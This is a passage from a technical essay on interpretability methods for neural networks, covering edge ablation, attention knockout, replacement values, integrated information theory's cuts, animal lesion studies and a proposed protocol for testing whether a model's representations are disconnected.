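4. Measure how far the output differs from the intact network's, and average over many pairs. If the other routes really don't matter, the average difference is zero.

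The two-layer network has four routes: straight to the output, through the first layer only, through the second layer only, and through both. Feeding 5 into the route through both layers and 1 into the other three gives 36, the same result as edge ablation. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can test only some of them in larger networks.

Wang and colleagues' version needs fewer choices. They change one sending head, hold the other attention heads at their ordinary values, and record what the receiving part computes. They then run the model again on the original sentence with only the receiving part set to that recorded value. MLP layers recompute as usual in the recording run, so a signal that travels through an MLP layer still counts as direct. A researcher who used this method to look for a direct link between two cameras could find one that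 runs through several MLP layers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, like causal scrubbing, takes the replacements for all the supposedly unimportant routes from a single counterfactual input. Components that carry the same colour therefore still agree after the replacement.

Listing all the routes that matter is difficult even in a small model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a two-layer language model with 16 attention heads continues repeated patterns. Their first list of routes explained 28.2% of the effect of the heads responsible. They revised the list several times, partly because one head turned out to favour repeated words even outside repeated patterns, and the final list explained 73.5%. Cutting only the routes on the first list would have left many others open.

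They also warn that their measure tests whether a set of routes is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If five components carry the same colour and the network decides by majority vote, any three are sufficient, so cutting the other two changes nothing even though they also carry the colour. Later components may also compensate for a lesion, as McGrath and colleagues found even in language models trained without dropout. A cut that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the link carried nothing.

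### Attention knockout

Attention moves information between tokens, so a researcher can also cut the link between two places in a text. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, called this attention knockout and used it to study sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The method has three steps:

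1. Choose the token that reads, usually the last one, and the tokens it should not be able to read, such as "Beats Music".
2. In every attention head of several neighbouring layers, set the score between them to minus infinity. The model converts scores into attention weights, and this score becomes a weight of exactly 0.
3. Let the rest of the model run normally, and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls.

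"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested about 1,200 sentences, such as "Beats Music is owned by", in each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. It blocked the last token's attention to earlier words in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The models apparently first collect what the question asks, then information about the subject.

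Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together because, if they had blocked only one, information about the subject might already have reached the last token in a lower layer. Information can also move from the subject to a third token in an early layer, and from there to the last token in a later layer. Blocking only the direct link between the subject and the last token doesn't close that route.

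The location of a link can also differ between models. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP layers' contributions to the subject's last token, ten layers at a time. Zeroing early MLP layers removed about 88% of the subject-related words that the token's representation favoured, while zeroing attention layers removed less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to factual recall at this token. A cut designed for one model may therefore not separate the same contents in another.

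Attention knockout could also create a disconnection on purpose. A researcher could put one copy of the lamp questions after the left camera's images and another after the right camera's, and block all attention between the two halves in every layer. Attention is the only way for information to move between tokens, so each half could name and compare its own lamps but couldn't use the other half's colours. As with Phua's agents, the wiring would guarantee this result, so the experiment would reveal nothing about how the intact model works, but it would show whether a set of tests can detect a known disconnection.

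### Why a cut link still needs a replacement value

When a researcher cuts a link, the component that read from it still needs an input. Attention knockout replaces the missing input with an enlarged version of whatever else the head was reading, because the attention weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.6 to the subject, 0.3 to the first token and 0.1 to a comma. Knocking out the subject raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head's output contains two and a half times as much from each of them. If the subject's weight had been 0.99, everything else would have become a hundred times larger.

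Edge ablation is also sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by giving every connection outside them its activation from a counterfactual prompt. When these connections were given their mean activations instead, accuracy at completing documentation in computer code was 0% for a 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but 92% for a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the replacement value increases with the number of connections cut.

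Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small for the task about Mary, John and the store, under several kinds of ablation. When they set the edges outside the circuit to optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Much of the damage from cutting edges can therefore come from false or conflicting information, as it can when researchers ablate whole components.

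Optimal constants are harder to use on edges because the best constant depends on which other edges the researcher has cut. Li and Janson learn the constants while searching for the circuit, and use one constant per component, so all the later components that lose its output receive the same value. *MIB* computes each component's constant once, before the search, and reuses it throughout. This is faster, but a constant that works well when one component is missing may give later layers misleading input when many connections are missing.

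### How integrated information theory defines a cut

Neuroscientists who work on integrated information theory have had to answer a similar question, because the theory defines integration as what a system does beyond what its separate parts do. They need a rule for separating the parts. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, give the following procedure:

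1. Choose a set of elements, such as neurons or logic gates, and hold everything outside it in its actual state.
2. Divide the set into two parts, and replace the signals that cross from one part to the other with independent noise.
3. Measure how much this changes what the set's current state implies about its possible past and future states.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the set, and keep the division that makes the least difference. If even that division makes a difference, the set is integrated.

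For example, an AND gate reads three other elements and switches on only if all three were on. If the gate is on, only one of the eight possible past states of those elements could have caused it. If noise replaces the three connections, the gate's state gives no information about the elements, so all eight past states are equally likely.

The noise has maximum entropy, so every possible state is equally likely. This resembles resample ablation, because the replacement varies and carries no information about the current state. But resampling draws its values from real inputs. If a component has two possible outputs and produces "red" on 90% of trials, resampling inserts "red" 90% of the time, while maximum-entropy noise inserts it half the time. The noise would also insert values that a component can produce but never does, so it is more likely than resampling to put a network into an off-distribution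 state.

The method has a further problem with activations, which are continuous. Barrett and Seth (2011) point out in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* that a continuous quantity without fixed limits has no unique maximum-entropy distribution. They proposed using the states that the system actually visits. Their criticism concerned an earlier version of the theory, but *Measuring Integrated Information* extends it to the 2014 version. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* adds the practical problem that some states of a real brain may never occur while anyone is observing it. This matters less for an artificial network, because a researcher can force it into any state.

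For a system divided into two parts, Barrett and Seth calculate

integrated information = I(whole) − I(part 1) − I(part 2)

where I is the amount of information that the present state of the whole, or of a part, gives about its own past state. They choose the division into parts by a rule that favours parts of similar size. Their distribution resembles the one used in resample ablation, but they don't intervene on the system at all. They describe the result as a measure of a process (what the system does), whereas a measure based on maximum-entropy noise partly reflects its capacity (what it could do). Their method might help researchers choose where to cut a network, but it can't show what the network would do after the cut.

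Barrett and Seth also make a small change to the earlier measure, which put separate noise on every connection into a part. They assign the noise to the outside elements instead, so an element with two outgoing connections sends the same noise along both. They report that this doesn't alter the measure's general behaviour. A researcher who resamples edges must likewise choose between one donor and several, and the choice may matter more in a trained network, because separate donors can give a reader two different colours for the same lamp.

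Oizumi and colleagues cut connections in one direction at a time. A purely feed-forward network has no backward connections, so cutting in that direction makes no difference, and on their theory the network is unconscious whatever it can do. A researcher can use the procedure without accepting that conclusion. With the cameras, a lesion might keep the left camera's colours from the right camera's reports but not the reverse, so the researcher should cut and test each direction separately.

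### Training a network with parts missing

A network trained with dropout has already run with random activations set to zero, so an ablation should disrupt it less. But ordinary dropout doesn't prepare a network for the loss of a whole link. If training switches off each unit independently 10% of the time, all 20 units of a link will be off together in one run out of 10²⁰. It would be better to switch off the entire link in some training runs. For example, He and Wu's model could train with its shared channel shut a tenth of the time. It should then learn to guess sensibly without the channel, and its accuracy on combined questions should fall only to about half, rather than to 20–30%.

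However, such training may change the organisation the researcher wants to study. A module that sometimes has to work without the channel can reduce its errors by relying more on its own records, so training may make the modules more independent before anyone makes a cut. Dropout could have the opposite effect, because the redundancy it encourages may leave enough copies of a colour for the comparison to succeed after a cut.

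*Circuit Condensation* also describes further training that makes a behaviour depend on a small circuit. On the Mary and John task, a median of 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut alone after this training, compared with 0% in circuits from models that had not had it. The researcher could therefore train two versions of the two-camera system, one with the link always open and one with it sometimes shut. If the same cut separates the cameras in both, neither the unfamiliar state nor the special training would explain the separation well.

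### Retraining after the lesion

Another remedy is to make the cut permanent and let the network adjust to it. Research on animals shows why this might help. In 2015 Otchy and colleagues reported that briefly silencing brain regions disrupted learned skills in rats and songbirds, but that the skills survived or recovered after permanent lesions to the same regions. If the regions had been necessary for the skills, destroying them should have done at least as much harm as silencing them.

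*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes how silencing one region in the songbirds impaired the song by disturbing the activity of a second region that receives its signals. The song recovered once the second region had adjusted its activity. The first region's signals seem to have kept the second in a working state, much as the toy component's constant 10 keeps the scaling reader working.

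Such side effects can appear quickly. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in monkeys. The activity of premotor neurons changed in both hemispheres as soon as the monkeys' movements became impaired. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that impairments are often most severe soon after a region stops working.

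An ordinary ablation in an AI system resembles brief silencing, because the weights never adjust to it. The network could therefore fail to make a comparison that it would make if later layers could recalibrate.

But behaviour may recover either because the lesioned region was never directly involved or because another region has taken over its function. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was severely abnormal for about two months and then recovered, although the circuit's activity had returned only partly to normal. Normal behaviour therefore doesn't show that the original mechanism is working again.

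Some animals have two routes to the same behavior before any damage occurs. *Methods matter* describes studies of two brain regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either region alone impaired these movements only temporarily, while damage to both impaired them persistently. If a comparison recovers after retraining, the researcher should look for a second route and cut that as well.

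With an AI system, the researcher can control what the network relearns. One possible experiment has two stages, with the cut in place throughout:

1. Let only the constants in later layers change, and train the system to name single lamps and do unrelated tasks. Constants are the same for every input, so they can't carry a lamp's colour themselves.
2. Let all the weights change, and include comparisons across the cameras in the training.

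If naming recovers in the first stage but comparisons across cameras stay at 50%, the shock of the lesion probably didn't cause the failure. If comparisons recover too, later layers probably needed recalibrating, although a new constant could also have activated a spare route. If comparisons recover only in the second stage, this shows that the system can learn to combine the colours, but not that it had another way to do so before. If the cut has closed every route, even the second stage can't raise comparisons above 50%.

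Training has effects of its own, so the researcher should give the same training to an intact copy and to a copy with an equally large cut elsewhere. Optimal ablation adjusts only the value sent along the cut link, so adjusting the constants in the first stage is a broader form of it.

### What each method could show

In the table below, a false positive makes an undivided system look divided. A false negative makes the researcher miss a link between two sets of contents, or a disconnection that the lesion caused. The replacement value and the place of the cut produce separate errors, so a researcher who resamples an edge should check the rows for both.

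| Method | What it could show | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whether later parts need anything the component supplies, including its average | Later layers lose a constant, and comparisons fail before naming does | Naming collapses too, which hides a disconnection |
| Mean | Whether they need what varies across the reference inputs | The mean removes the only copy of a colour, which looks like lost access to it | All the reference inputs share the content, so it remains in the mean |
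| Resample | Whether answers follow the donor's content | The donor's colour contradicts a surviving copy, as if there were two reporters | Many donors happen to have the right colour, so the average effect is small |
| Counterfactual | Whether one chosen fact travels through the component | The altered fact conflicts with the rest of the input | The replacement still carries the fact, perhaps with its labels reversed |
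| Optimal | Whether damage remains with the least harmful constant | No constant can stand for "unknown", so all of them mislead | The constant activates a spare route |
| Any of these on a node | Whether any reader needs the component | Losing a content looks like losing the link to it | Damage to naming hides the loss of a link |
| Any of these on an edge | Whether one reader needs the component directly | The cut disables one way of comparing, while the contents can still meet elsewhere | The content reaches the reader by another route |

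Zero ablation on a node is the weakest evidence for a disconnection, because it removes both the node's average output and the content that varies with the input from every downstream component at once. Edge ablation is better suited, especially when the replacement keeps the average. But even a perfect edge cut affects only one downstream component, and two sets of contents could be combined in many places in a large model.

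### A test protocol

The following order puts the cheap checks first and leaves retraining, which changes the model, until last.

1. **Describe the cut and predict the result.** Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and which components to include. The researcher should also name the reference inputs and donors. People already make these choices in ordinary circuit research. Fixing them before a test of divided reports is a proposal.
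2. **Test the intact system.** It should name lamps accurately and find comparisons within a camera as hard as comparisons across cameras. This is a proposal.
3. **Test the tests.** Block all attention between two halves of a text to create a known disconnection, and add noise throughout another copy to create known degradation. The test questions should distinguish the two. He and Wu's shut channel and Phua's noisy workspace are separate precedents, but the direct comparison is a proposal.
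4. **Search for links.** Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of cutting every edge from the network's gradients. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the underlying method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are linear approximations, so the researcher has to confirm them with real cuts. Researchers have used this search on other tasks.
5. **Cut the links with several replacement values.** Keep the result of every trial, along with its donor. Li and Janson have compared replacement values on edges, but for ordinary language tasks.
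6. **Add matched controls.** *Circuit Condensation* reports a median accuracy of 52% on the Mary and John task after cutting a circuit's connections, compared with 98% after cutting as many random ones. Gurnee and colleagues matched the size of the change instead. Matching both in one experiment on divided reports is a proposal.
7. **Close other routes.** Block more layers, and ablate backup components together with the main ones. Researchers have tried both, in separate experiments on other tasks.
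8. **Retrain with the cut in place.** Withhold comparisons across cameras at first, and include them only in the second stage. This is a proposal.

Agreement between replacement values in the fifth step means more than every method making the system worse. The methods should produce particular scores. Suppose the researcher cuts the edge that carries lamp A's colour to the comparing part, and the system still names every lamp with 97% accuracy. If the comparing part has no other source for the colour, its accuracy in comparing A with C should be:

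- about 50% with the mean or the optimal constant;
- 94% with resampling when lamp A has the same colour in the donor trial, and 6% when it has the other colour, which averages 50%;
- about 6% with a counterfactual that always reverses lamp A's colour.

General damage would be unlikely to follow the donor's colour in this way. Zero ablation gives no clear prediction, because the researcher doesn't know how the comparing part treats a zero. If zeros lowered naming to 70% and comparisons to 58%, the comparisons would be as accurate as expected from general damage, and the result wouldn't be evidence for or against a disconnection.

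Agreement between a constant and a donor is stronger evidence than agreement between the mean and an optimal constant. The search for an optimal constant usually starts from the mean, so those two methods may share a mistake, whereas a constant removes the colour and a donor supplies another one. All the methods can still be wrong at once if the researcher has cut the wrong edge or if the edge serves only one way of comparing. The researcher should therefore repeat the cuts with another task that combines the cameras.

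If comparisons fail with resampling but still succeed with an optimal constant, either the donors supplied false information or the constant opened a backup route. Checking whether the wrong answers match the donors' colours would test the first explanation, and cutting the suspected backup route while keeping the same constant would test the second.
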